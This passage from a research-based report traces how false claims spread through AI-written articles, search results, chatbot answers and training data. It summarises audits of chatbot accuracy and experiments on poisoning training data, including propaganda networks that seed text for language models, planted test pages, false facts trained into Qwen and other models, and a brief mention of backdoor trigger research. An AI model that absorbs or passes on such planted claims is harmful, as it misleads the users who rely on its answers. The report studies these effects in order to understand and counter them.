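When search returned AI-written articles, more of the new articles repeated the false claim in full, but fewer endorsed it by presenting it as true. An article can also repeat a claim without endorsing it, by attributing it to other people. One article about the NASA briefing said, "Most community posts place the event in Houston", then added that others placed it in Washington, without saying which was correct.

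The article gives the next writer the event, the date and the wrong city, which is everything needed to repeat the claim. A fact-checker who looked only for endorsement of the error would miss this. The article would have passed on nothing false if it had mentioned only Washington, and it would have passed on a correction with the error if it had called Houston a mistake. Each branch had eight final articles about the briefing. Six of them contained Houston without rejecting it when the models received outside material, and all eight did when articles returned. Two articles endorsed the error with outside material, and none did when articles returned.

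The phrase "most community posts" is also an example of source dependence. Liu had supplied six copies of one false account and two of one correct account, so the majority described in the article consisted of copies of a single account.

Later retellings could remove this caution. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's library chains, the place name survived every retelling, while half of the hedges were gone after the first. If another model shortened the article about the briefing, it might well keep "Houston" and drop "most community posts", turning an error that nobody had endorsed into a plain statement. Liu did not test this step.

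The differences between the branches are small. Only the rise in complete false claims has an interval that excludes zero, so the fall in endorsement may be due to chance. But the fall also appeared when Liu counted all three rounds after the split (from 66 to 41 of 288 articles) and when a second model judged the final articles (from 19 to 9).

The rise in false claims also came mostly from one model, Kimi, which produced six of the seven additional articles. The second judge found no increase in any of the other three models. Liu's intervals account for variation in the choice of facts but not in the choice of models.

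The false claim persisted mostly because of the outside material. Even without returned articles, 85 of the 96 final articles contained the complete false claim, so returning articles could not have raised that number much. This is unsurprising, since there were three false accounts for every correct one and the instructions were to write an article based on the supplied material.

In a further test, Liu removed the false detail from past articles and checked whether new articles still repeated it. In the NASA article, "place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location", and nothing else changed. Two of the models then wrote new articles from either the original or the edited versions. Across the twelve facts, 35 of 48 articles based on the originals included the false claim without rejecting it, compared with 36 of 48 based on the edited versions. In a second run, both figures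 were 36. One model that received the edited NASA article still wrote that most community posts placed the event in Houston.

Past articles may still have some influence despite this result. Only 28 of the 60 past articles in the full test, which included three extra facts, met the conditions for editing, and the outside reports continued to supply the false details. In one of the extra cases, a false quotation, GLM repeated the error in both of its articles before the edit and in neither afterwards, in both runs. But cleaning up old AI-written articles is unlikely to remove an error while its original source is still in the search results. Liu's mix of material most resembles a subject with few reliable pages, where a handful of false ones can dominate the search results.

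## False claims in AI answers: cases and audits

Liu and the other experimenters could follow a false claim from one round to the next because they had supplied the pages themselves. On the open web, a claim may appear on twenty sites and in several chatbots' answers with no record of who copied whom. The clearest cases are therefore those in which the person who published the falsehood later described what happened to it.

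### A paper that Claude Shannon never wrote

In 2023 Daniel Griffin, an information science researcher, posted two false chatbot answers about Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on a blog. He presented them as examples of error and noted that they were untrue. According to Sims, in *AI hallucinations and can influence search results and other AI*, Microsoft's Bing and Google's chatbot Bard then repeated the claims as fact. They credited Shannon with a paper he never wrote and did not indicate that the information came from another chatbot.

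This case completed the loop through search. Chatbots invented something, a person published it, and other AI systems found the page and repeated it. Griffin never believed the answers, but the warning was lost when they were repeated, much as the hedges were in the library story.

Sims does not report that anyone republished Bing's answer, and Microsoft corrected the error. Microsoft also suggested that such mistakes are more likely on subjects that people have written little about. A paper that does not exist is an extreme example because it has no reviews or library records, so a page about the mistake may well be the best match for a question about the paper.

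### The Google update that never happened

In 2025 Lily Ray, a consultant who helps websites rank well in search results, asked the AI search tool Perplexity for the latest news in her field. It described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update", supposedly a broad change in how Google ranks pages. Ray explains in *The AI Slop Loop* that this was obviously wrong to a specialist, because Google had not named its core updates for years and already had a search feature called Perspectives. Perplexity's two sources were posts on marketing agencies' blogs, which Ray judged to be AI-written.

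The same update appeared on several other websites. ChatGPT and Google's AI answers also described it, and one answer explained how it had supposedly changed the ranking of results. When Ray questioned a model further, its answers seemed to indicate that the update had never happened. The model may have had enough information to catch the error but not used it in its first answer.

Ray's "working theory" is that one AI-written article invented the update, automated sites copied it, and other sites copied them. The evidence shows that false pages existed and that at least one AI answer relied on them, but not which article came first. A person may therefore have started the story, perhaps by misunderstanding the real Perspectives feature. Ray also calls the process a loop that compounds over time, but gives no count of the pages at different dates. The claim lasted for months, but without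 those counts we can't tell whether its multiplier was above one.

In January 2026 Ray ran a test with a false claim of known origin, publishing an AI-written article on her own blog about another core update that had not happened. The article said Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews reported the update as real. Ray believes no other site was making the claim. This counts against her explanation that AI systems treat repetition as consensus, because one page was enough here.

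When Ray asked about the pizza, the AI Overview connected it to a real event, Google's trouble with pizza-related questions in 2024. Of the documented cases, this one comes closest to the first premise of the argument, because the system combined an invented detail with a true one into a better story than the article's. But it is only one answer, and a question about Google and pizza makes that connection likely. ChatGPT also repeated the false update but noted that the announcement didn't match Google's usual communications.

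Ray deleted the article after people reported seeing its false claims in news feeds and on sites that copy other sites' content. Ray did not test whether later AI answers used those copies.

A BBC journalist ran a similar test by publishing an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs on a personal website with few visitors. Within a day, Google's AI products and ChatGPT repeated the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude did not. The test shows how quickly a false claim can enter AI answers, but because a person wrote the page, it does not show AI systems repeating false claims generated by AI.

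### AI-written encyclopedias

An error in an encyclopedia can spread further than one on a blog because people and AI systems use encyclopedias as references. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* describes small Wikipedia editions filled with machine translations. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. In the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, the magazine estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained uncorrected machine-translated text.

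When a language has few other websites, Wikipedia may supply much of the text a model learns it from. A model trained on bad translations would write the language badly, someone might add its output to Wikipedia, and the next model would learn from that. The estimates cover only the first part of this cycle, the translated pages. To establish the rest, a researcher would have to show that a later model learned a particular mistake from a Wikipedia page.

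AI translation can also introduce false statements. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles* reports that paid contributors used AI to translate existing articles, and some translations swapped the sources or added paragraphs based on unrelated material. Wikipedia's editors discovered the problem, restricted several of the contributors and introduced new rules. Language editions with only a handful of volunteers may not have enough editors to do this.

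Grokipedia, an encyclopedia generated by the AI of Elon Musk's company xAI, is a clearer case of one company's model using another's output as a source. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* summarises tests by the Guardian in which ChatGPT cited Grokipedia on the Iranian government's links to a telecommunications company and on the British historian Richard Evans.

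Grokipedia has also carried false claims. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta says its original entry about her falsely accused her team at the Stanford Internet Observatory of censoring 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. People had started the claim, and before Grokipedia existed, one of them gave it an official-looking source by putting it into the Congressional record through written testimony. DiResta and the Guardian looked at different claims, so their accounts do not show the same false claim passing from Grokipedia into ChatGPT.

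### Data voids and the Pravda network

Google attributed the hot-dog result to a data void, a topic with so few reliable pages that a handful of false ones can dominate search results. Sadeghi (2025) gives a more serious example in *AI and Data Voids*. In January 2025, Russian state media claimed that a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike while training Ukrainian forces. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor, but several chatbots repeated the story. In contrast, reporters had covered the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha extensively, and every chatbot tested except China's DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity.

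Anyone who invents an event creates a data void, at least for a while. Reporters have no reason to write about a nonexistent pilot, for example, until the false story is prominent enough to debunk.

Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. In March 2025 the company drew attention to the Pravda network, about 150 websites that spread pro-Russian material. The sites write almost nothing themselves, so they are not independent sources. They republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and about 40 of them are Russian-language sites with web addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024.

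The American Sunlight Project, a research group, gave the name "LLM grooming" to the suspected aim of publishing so much propaganda that language models absorb it. The Alliance for Securing Democracy says the material does enter training data. A chatbot's link to a Pravda page cannot confirm this, because the chatbot probably found the page through search.

Most of these falsehoods begin with people, so chatbots that repeat them do not yet create a feedback loop. But Sadeghi reports that Chinese and Russian state media have quoted chatbots' answers to support unproven claims, which could create one. If a chatbot later found those reports, it would be drawing on AI output published under a news organisation's name. Chatbots could also pick up false claims through Wikipedia, where some pages have cited the Pravda network, according to EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian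 disinformation.

Attempts to influence chatbots also come from outside Russia. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a supposed American think tank with Israeli funding whose website published more than half a million words in nine days. This example documents an effort to sway chatbots but does not measure its effect.

False claims can also reach AI answers through established news outlets, which usually fill data voids. In June 2025 the Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au carried a false story that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran, and NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated it. A system that favoured established newspapers would have had more reason to accept this story than the one about the Danish pilot.

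### How often chatbots repeat false claims

NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims a third of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran their own test the following month and found a rate of 5%. They criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions, withholding its full list of prompts and counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

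Later audits of whole products, with web search switched on, produced figures that varied just as widely. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that the American broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on current news. Twenty-two public broadcasters, including Germany's DW, graded news answers from four AI assistants.

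| Audit | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in the news, including leading and malicious prompts | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts based on pro-Russian claims | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 foreign falsehoods, each in a neutral and a leading version | Not challenging the claim at all | 7% |
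| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | 2,100 multiple-choice questions on BBC reports | Choosing a wrong answer | 4% to 31%, depending on the model |
| DW and other broadcasters | News questions | At least one significant issue | 45% |

These audits don't establish a single error rate for chatbots. Much of the variation in their results comes from the auditors asking different questions and counting different things.

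### Leading questions

According to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard tests chatbots with prompts from three kinds of user: one with an ordinary question, one who assumes the false claim is true, and one who wants help producing propaganda. The results show how well a chatbot's safeguards work in all three cases, but an average across them may not match how often ordinary users see errors, because most people don't ask for a fake news article.

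A false assumption in a question can make AI models' answers much less accurate. In Suzgun's study, models answered 88% to 96% of well-formed questions correctly, but only 19% to 70% when the researchers changed a detail so that the question described the event wrongly. The most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

Half of NPR's questions also contained a false assumption, but the chatbots usually caught it. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise. Foreign propaganda of this kind attracts fact-checkers, and NewsGuard had already debunked every claim in the test. Small errors, such as a question that puts a real event in the wrong town or a newspaper report that gives the wrong month for a bridge closure, are rarely fact-checked, so chatbots may be less likely to catch them than well-known false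 claims.

### Obscure topics

Alyukov and colleagues put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times from each of two countries, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 34 cited a Pravda site, almost all in response to very specific questions, often about names, numbers or places that only Pravda's stories mentioned. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids explain the results better than grooming, because successful grooming should have produced Pravda citations across all sorts of questions.

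The two explanations are compatible, though. A propagandist can exploit an existing void or create one by inventing an event, and either would produce the pattern in the study. The study is evidence against the fear that the network has taken over AI answers in general, since only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Another third or so of the citations presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which is less harmful but still treats a propaganda site as a legitimate source. The study used only 13 prompts, so choosing a few different ones could have changed the rates considerably.

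More recently, Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, and colleagues similarly found that models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of those that none had (reported in Abu-Fadel, 2026). Part of this gap may reflect differences between the claims themselves, since fact-checkers don't choose claims at random. However, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave it misinformation about AI-generated images, wars and royal disputes both before and after it had published articles on them.

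The language of a question can affect how accurately a model answers it. Models in Suzgun's study answered 79% of questions correctly in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other languages. When they answered in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and so missed details that only the Hindi reports contained.

### Search on and off

Suzgun and colleagues found that accuracy was between 89% and 97% with web search and between 51% and 61% without it. Guessing among five options would give 20%. In *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, by contrast, NewsGuard blames the rise in false answers on chatbots that now search a web polluted with misinformation instead of declining to answer.

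Suzgun's and NewsGuard's results can both be right. Suzgun's questions came from BBC articles that are easy to find, so a search usually led to a page with the correct answer. Failures to find the right source accounted for over 70% of the models' errors. NewsGuard chooses topics because false claims about them are circulating, so a search is much more likely to turn up a false page. But NewsGuard compared chatbots a year apart instead of switching search on and off in the same models, and other things about the chatbots had changed too.

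### Refusals and mixed answers

In NewsGuard's audits, the share of chatbot responses that repeated false claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Debunking also improved, as the technology news site The Decoder points out, with the share of responses that debunked the claim rising from 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, an increase of about a third.

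The failure rate in an older NewsGuard audit depends heavily on how responses are counted. Axios' *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda* breaks down the audit's 570 responses: 152 repeated a false claim outright, 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, 144 were refusals and 245 were debunks. The failure rate is 27% if only outright repetitions count, 32% if those with disclaimers are included, and 42% if refusals are also left out of the total.

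A refusal misleads nobody and gives nobody a false answer to publish, so it doesn't add to the feedback loop as a false answer can. But it also doesn't correct false beliefs, so someone who already believes the story about the Danish pilot will still believe it after a chatbot declines to comment.

Answers that neither clearly debunk a false claim nor completely fail to challenge it raise a similar problem. According to Abu-Fadel, the chatbots in NPR's test failed to challenge a false narrative in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%, and fully debunked it in only about three-quarters, which leaves close to a fifth in between. In one of these, Meta's chatbot attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The chatbot didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. Anyone who copied the opening into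 an article would have repeated the claim with a respectable source and no warning.

NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search, and the chatbots did better. The first page of search results failed 18 times out of 120 (15%), even under a generous standard. A page passed if at least one relevant link did not simply repeat the falsehood, whether or not a user would have opened that link.

The AI summaries above search results did worse than either. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly debunked the claims, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed to debunk them. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers contained useful context. Bing no longer shows a summary for the failed questions that NPR sent to Microsoft.

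### Everyday questions

Google has also disputed a test of its AI Overviews on plain factual questions. Ray cites a New York Times report that the overviews were accurate 91% of the time, and calculates from Google's total searches that they produce tens of millions of errors an hour. That estimate holds only if every search produces an overview and ordinary searches are as difficult as the test. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports that Google complained about a study that used one AI to grade another on SimpleQA, an old set of questions. OpenAI chose those questions partly because they made earlier models hallucinate, so they are probably harder than what most people type into Google.

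Correct answers can still have poor sources. In research from Washington University in St. Louis cited by NPR, the linked pages did not support about one in nine claims in AI Overviews. A small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated. Most lacked a citation, which leaves a writer with no linked page to check them against before publishing.

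## How false text in training data becomes a model's answer

A chatbot that learned a false claim in training can repeat it even with web search switched off. The argument's fourth premise is that AI-written text returns to models through training and that they learn its false claims as facts. Researchers have good estimates of how much AI-written text is on the web, and experiments show that false text can change what a model answers. There is much less evidence about which pages companies select for training.

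### How much of the web AI writes

Most measurements of AI-generated text on the web start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a large snapshot of the public web roughly once a month. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million of its pages, dating from 2019 to 2026. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is a similar Pew Research Center study of English pages. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) classified whole sites rather than single pages, while *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked only at newly published websites in the Internet Archive. Graphite's count, reported in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), covers only new articles.

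| Source | What it counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with at least 500 characters of text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
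| Graphite, in Axios | New English articles | Early 2025 to early 2026 | About 50% |
| He and colleagues | Sites in Common Crawl that are mostly AI-written | January to July 2026 | 20.9% |
| He and colleagues | Sites in Bing results that are mostly AI-written | 2025 | 13.6% |

Many web pages date from before ChatGPT, so AI can write a third or a half of new pages and still account for a much smaller share of all pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that this share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

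People are less likely to come across AI-written pages than these totals suggest. Visokay and colleagues estimated the share at 11.6% on the sites with the most links from other important sites, such as Wikimedia and the European Union, and 27.5% on the least connected sites, which include small businesses and personal pages. The Bing figure is also lower than the Common Crawl figure, but it covers only how-to questions and is from a year earlier, so growth in AI-written pages could explain part of the difference.

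None of these figures measures falsehood. Dolezal and colleagues had people check claims from their sample and found no significant link between the amount of AI-written text and the rate of factual errors. But according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, this check covered only about 250 websites and only clearly refutable claims. A summary that turns a councilman's prediction into a general risk would probably have passed it. Dolezal and colleagues did find that AI-written websites were more similar to one another in content than other websites were.

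### How detectors estimate the share

The detector in the Pew study, Open Pangram, learned from labelled examples of human and AI writing, and scores each text from 0 to 1. The study by He and colleagues used Binoculars, which needs no labelled examples. Binoculars measures how easily a language model can predict the text, compared with how easily it can predict another model's word choices, and classifies unusually predictable text as AI-written. He and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged a site that hosts the Bible, which language models predict well because it appears so often in their training text.

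Even a low false alarm rate matters when most text is human-written. If AI writes 5% of sites and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the others, about a sixth of the flagged sites will be human-written. He and colleagues reduced the false alarm rate to 0.12% by judging each site on 15 pages instead of one.

Detectors also miss AI-written text, so the share of flagged pages can be too low. If a detector catches a proportion c of AI-written pages and wrongly flags a proportion f of human-written ones, then

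true share = (flagged share − f) / (c − f).

According to the Pew Research Center, its detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably by mistake. Visokay and colleagues found that the same detector caught about 72% of fully AI-written English text in test sets. Adjusting Pew's 10% for these rates gives (10 − 1)/(72 − 1), or about 13%.

That is still far below the 33% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for pages written only in English. They seem to have set the detector to flag text more readily, since it flagged 4.5% of such pages from before 2022. Pew's stricter setting probably missed more AI-written pages than the 72% implies. Visokay and colleagues also left out very short pages, and their statistical model allows the error rates to vary with a page's language, length and type of site. Their estimate is probably better for longer pages, but it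 depends more on assumptions about what detectors miss.

### From the web to a training set

Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection of training text, and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. But a page in Common Crawl may not reach a training set, because developers discard duplicates and pages that fail quality tests. When Graf and colleagues simulated this selection with Dolma 3's filters, it removed more than nine in ten of the pages they tested.

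*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that the filters assess a document's form and do not check whether its content is correct. They would rate a well-punctuated article with the wrong month for a bridge closure as highly as one with the right month.

Some training-data filters may favour AI-written pages. Developers often pick a set of high-quality texts and keep the web pages that most resemble it. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) notes that a language model may have written these texts. Developers trained one such filter partly on AI-written instructions, and *Gaperon* (2025) suggests that it may therefore favour pages with a short question, a direct answer and brief reasoning. Many AI-written pages have this format, but neither paper measures how many pass the filters.

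The 20.9% figure from He and colleagues comes closest to a measurement, because they counted only pages that had passed the quality filter of an earlier version of Dolma. But it is a share of websites, and no company trains on exactly that sample. *SynthSentry* (2026) concludes that developers have to assume any large crawl contains AI-written text "to an unknown degree".

### Why one false page rarely matters

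As a rough approximation, a model that fits its training text well gives each month a probability equal to the share of pages about the bridge closure that give that month. If one page in a hundred wrongly gives May instead of June, the model assigns "May" a probability of about 1%, and it will still answer "June" if it always picks the most likely word. If only three pages mention the closure and two of them give May, the model is more likely to answer "May".

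A single page about an obscure event may have no effect. Some training runs for Meta's Llama 4 used 30 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), according to *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). A 700-token article is about one part in 43 billion of that. Kalai's argument about birthdays also applies here, because a date that appears only once is hard to learn, whether it is right or wrong.

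Repetition gives the model more chances to learn the claim, especially if the wording varies enough that the copies aren't removed as duplicates. A model trained on many versions of a claim is also more likely to repeat it in answer to a question that resembles none of them. Developers may add to the variety themselves, turning one false page into several before training starts. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* notes that they now often rephrase training text on a large scale. When Graf and colleagues tested such rewriting, about two-thirds of the claims designed to influence a model's beliefs survived.

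### Mixing true and false versions

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested how the proportion of false text in training data affects a model's answers. They further trained four Qwen2.5 models, with between 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights, on text about 52 facts. Each fact had a true version and a plausible false one, such as Paris or Marseille for the capital of France and 1918 or 1922 for the end of the First World War. They wrote both versions in many forms, including news, forum posts and encyclopedia entries, and varied the share of text that was false.

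| Share of false versions in training | Share of answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% |
| 50% | 27% to 33% |
| 90% to 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

Typically, a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither version. When the models were trained on an even mixture of true and false text, somewhat fewer of the remaining answers were false than true, perhaps because the models had already learned the true versions in their original training. A competing true account therefore gives a good deal of protection, but a false version can appear in many answers without outnumbering the true one in the training text.

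As the share of false text rose, the models mostly swapped true answers for false ones and did not become more undecided. Individual answers also tended to change abruptly after staying the same for long stretches of training. A developer who checked a model during one of those stretches could wrongly conclude that the false text was having no effect.

Surprisingly, concrete and well-known facts shifted more than specialised ones. But Churina and colleagues gave every fact the same exposure, whereas the web has far more correct pages about the capital of France than about the closure of a local bridge, so the result does not establish that famous facts are at greater risk on the web. They also did not compare varied wording with a single repeated sentence, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the variety added.

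### What a model answers and what it then does

People also use a model's knowledge indirectly, for instance when the model plans a journey or briefs a minister. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether a false fact that a model gives in a direct answer also affects decisions that depend on that fact.

Researchers trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained control models the same way with the true capitals. The direct test compared the probabilities each model gave the true and false capitals as the end of a sentence. The models trained on false statements gave the false capital the higher probability 95.8% to 100% of the time.

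The researchers then used each model in a guessing game with eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. Without seeing the cards, the model answered seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" A fixed rule picked the card that best matched its answers. The correct answers for any two cards differed on four of the seven questions, so a single wrong answer could not change the result.

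| Model | False capital in direct test | False card, true training | False card, false training | Right card, true training | Right card, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
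| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

Training on false text made the eight models choose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. The models had learned to complete a sentence with "Berlin", but their answers to the yes-or-no questions still mostly pointed to Paris. The form of the question explains part of this gap. On a single question that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest Qwen model favoured the false side 42.4% of the time after training on false text, compared with 27% to 29% after training on true text. The rule that picked the card then corrected some of the remaining errors.

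A direct question can therefore make a false claim look more influential than it is, but it can also fail to reveal damage. Gemma's accuracy in the game fell by 26.4 points, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. In the other cases it chose a third city, which can happen when some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin. When Tian and Rizoiu halved the number of false statements, the smallest Qwen model still gave the right answer about some capitals, but those capitals accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which false training changed the choice from the true card to the false one. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way in only about three games.

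Training a model on the correct fact did not always correct its decisions. Tian and Rizoiu trained some of the affected models on the true capitals until they preferred the right one in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. In the game, these models picked the right card 10.8% of the time, slightly less often than chance, while control models with the same extra training picked it 88.4% of the time.

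That failure occurred when the false statements had replaced the true ones. When the training data had included both, corrected models still picked the right card 82.7% of the time, which again suggests that a competing account helps. This evidence comes from three runs of one model, though. In Llama and Gemma, the corrective training also damaged the control models' play, so it is too early to conclude that corrections generally fail. In another test, further training that left out the affected countries did not fix the problem either, and false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

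### The arson story

Tian and Rizoiu also used a real piece of misinformation from Australia's bushfires in January 2020, when Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people over various matters, and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The posts inflated the number and told a simple story about who had caused the fires.

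The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from these posts, mixed with other text. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text only. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Ten of the twelve requests did not mention arson.

After training on the false posts, the model stated in 15 of 36 answers that police had arrested people for arson, compared with three after the corrected posts and one after neutral text. Seven of the 15 gave the number 183, while others gave 133, 18 or 13. A fact-checker who searched the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of those containing the false claim.

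In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. When the training text described arrests for arson but gave the correct count of 24, 58% of answers asserted arson arrests. When it described the charges correctly but gave the false count of 183, no answers asserted arson arrests, although 42% repeated the false count. The model could therefore learn the false story and the false number independently.

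This is the clearest example so far of a narrative outlasting a fact. The opposite happened in Ghafouri and Ferrara's library chains, where "40%" survived but its connection to the parks project disappeared. A model rewriting an article can copy the number from the text, whereas a model that learned the article in training has to reproduce it from its weights, and an arbitrary figure may be harder to store than a familiar idea such as arrests for arson. The result may therefore reflect familiarity rather than a general tendency to favour stories. The experiment can't separate the two because it did not compare the claim with an equally familiar one that told no story.

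The number 183 could still affect decisions after the model began giving it less often. The researchers asked the models how many people police had charged with lighting fires, and checked whether the answer exceeded 50 or 100. As training went on, answers of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to three, but wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86. The posts did not cause all of these errors, because the model trained on neutral text also got 68 decisions wrong and often answered 133. Corrected posts reduced the errors to 48, which was still half of the decisions.

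### Concentrated training and diluted claims

All of these experiments trained already pre-trained models on false text, in far higher concentrations than a false claim would normally reach. Churina's training text consisted entirely of the 52 facts, and the bushfire passages made up 1.76% of the training text in their experiment. In a pre-training run of 30 trillion tokens, that share would be more than 500 billion tokens about one claim.

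Graf and colleagues pre-trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights on web text from Dolma 3, mixed with small amounts of text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. This added text made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the total. It made the models more likely to prefer the favoured company in comparisons that were not in their training data. At the higher concentrations, the effect was about as strong in large models as in small ones.

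Further training on ordinary conversations weakened the effect, especially in the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, whereas one with 709 million weights kept less than 15%. Today's leading models are far larger and go through much more post-training, so they might keep even less. The effect Graf and colleagues measured was a preference between two companies, which may be easier to shift than a model's answer about a well-documented fact.

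Even their lowest concentration was high for a single false claim. In a training run of 30 trillion tokens, 0.001% is 300 million tokens, or more than 400,000 articles of 700 tokens each, and few false claims appear in that many. But the number of pages may matter more than their share of the training data. Graf and colleagues cite research on hidden triggers, phrases that make a model misbehave, in which surprisingly few documents were needed regardless of the size of the model or the training set. A trigger phrase normally appears nowhere else in the training text, so no other pages contradict what the model learns about it, as thousands would for a false claim about the capital of France.

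An invented event is more like the trigger. Almost every early page about the Danish pilot who supposedly died in Ukraine would have supported the story, even though those pages were a tiny fraction of the web. No experiment described here tested pre-training in which false text was a tiny share of the whole training set but nearly all of the text on one subject. Concentrated training also happens outside experiments, as when a company trains an existing model further on a small collection of its own documents. In such a collection, a few dozen AI-written articles that repeat one mistake could supply most of what the model learns about the subject.

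## When the loop makes errors grow and when they fade

The fifth premise of the argument is that more errors return to AI models than correction removes. Most of the experiments described so far follow an error through one part of the loop, such as a chain of retellings, a search index or a single round of training. A short formula can combine these parts to help work out what an error needs to spread, though it is only an illustration and its numbers are made up.

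### A formula for returning errors

Let x(t) be the share of accounts of some subject that carry an error in round t. To write the next round's accounts, AI models draw on a mixture of text. A share a of the mixture is returned text, which derives from earlier AI output. The rest is fresh data, which comes from new observation or reporting. Reporters make mistakes too, so a share x0 of the fresh data carries the error. The last quantity, g, is how much one round of copying and correcting multiplies the error in returned text. Then

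x(t+1) = (1 − a)·x0 + a·g·x(t).

Suppose that 2% of fresh accounts carry the error and that the first round starts at the same level.

| Returned share (a) | Multiplier (g) | a × g | What happens to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | Falls to about 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.60 | Settles at 2.5% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.96 | Settles at 10% |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.08 | Keeps growing |

When 50% or 80% of the text is returned, the error stops growing even though g is above one, because fresh data keeps diluting it. The error accelerates only if a × g is above one, and settles at (1 − a)·x0/(1 − a·g) if it is below one.

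When 90% of the text is returned, the error reaches about 7% after ten rounds and 18% after twenty. It would pass 100% in the 41st round, which is impossible, so the formula must fail before then. A real error would spread more slowly as fewer correct accounts were left to replace, or as more people noticed it. The speed also depends heavily on the length of a round, since twenty rounds could take a few weeks through search but a decade or more through training.

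With no fresh data, a equals 1, so whether the error grows depends only on g, which corresponds to the loudspeaker's volume in the microphone example. If half of the text is fresh, the error grows only if g exceeds 2.

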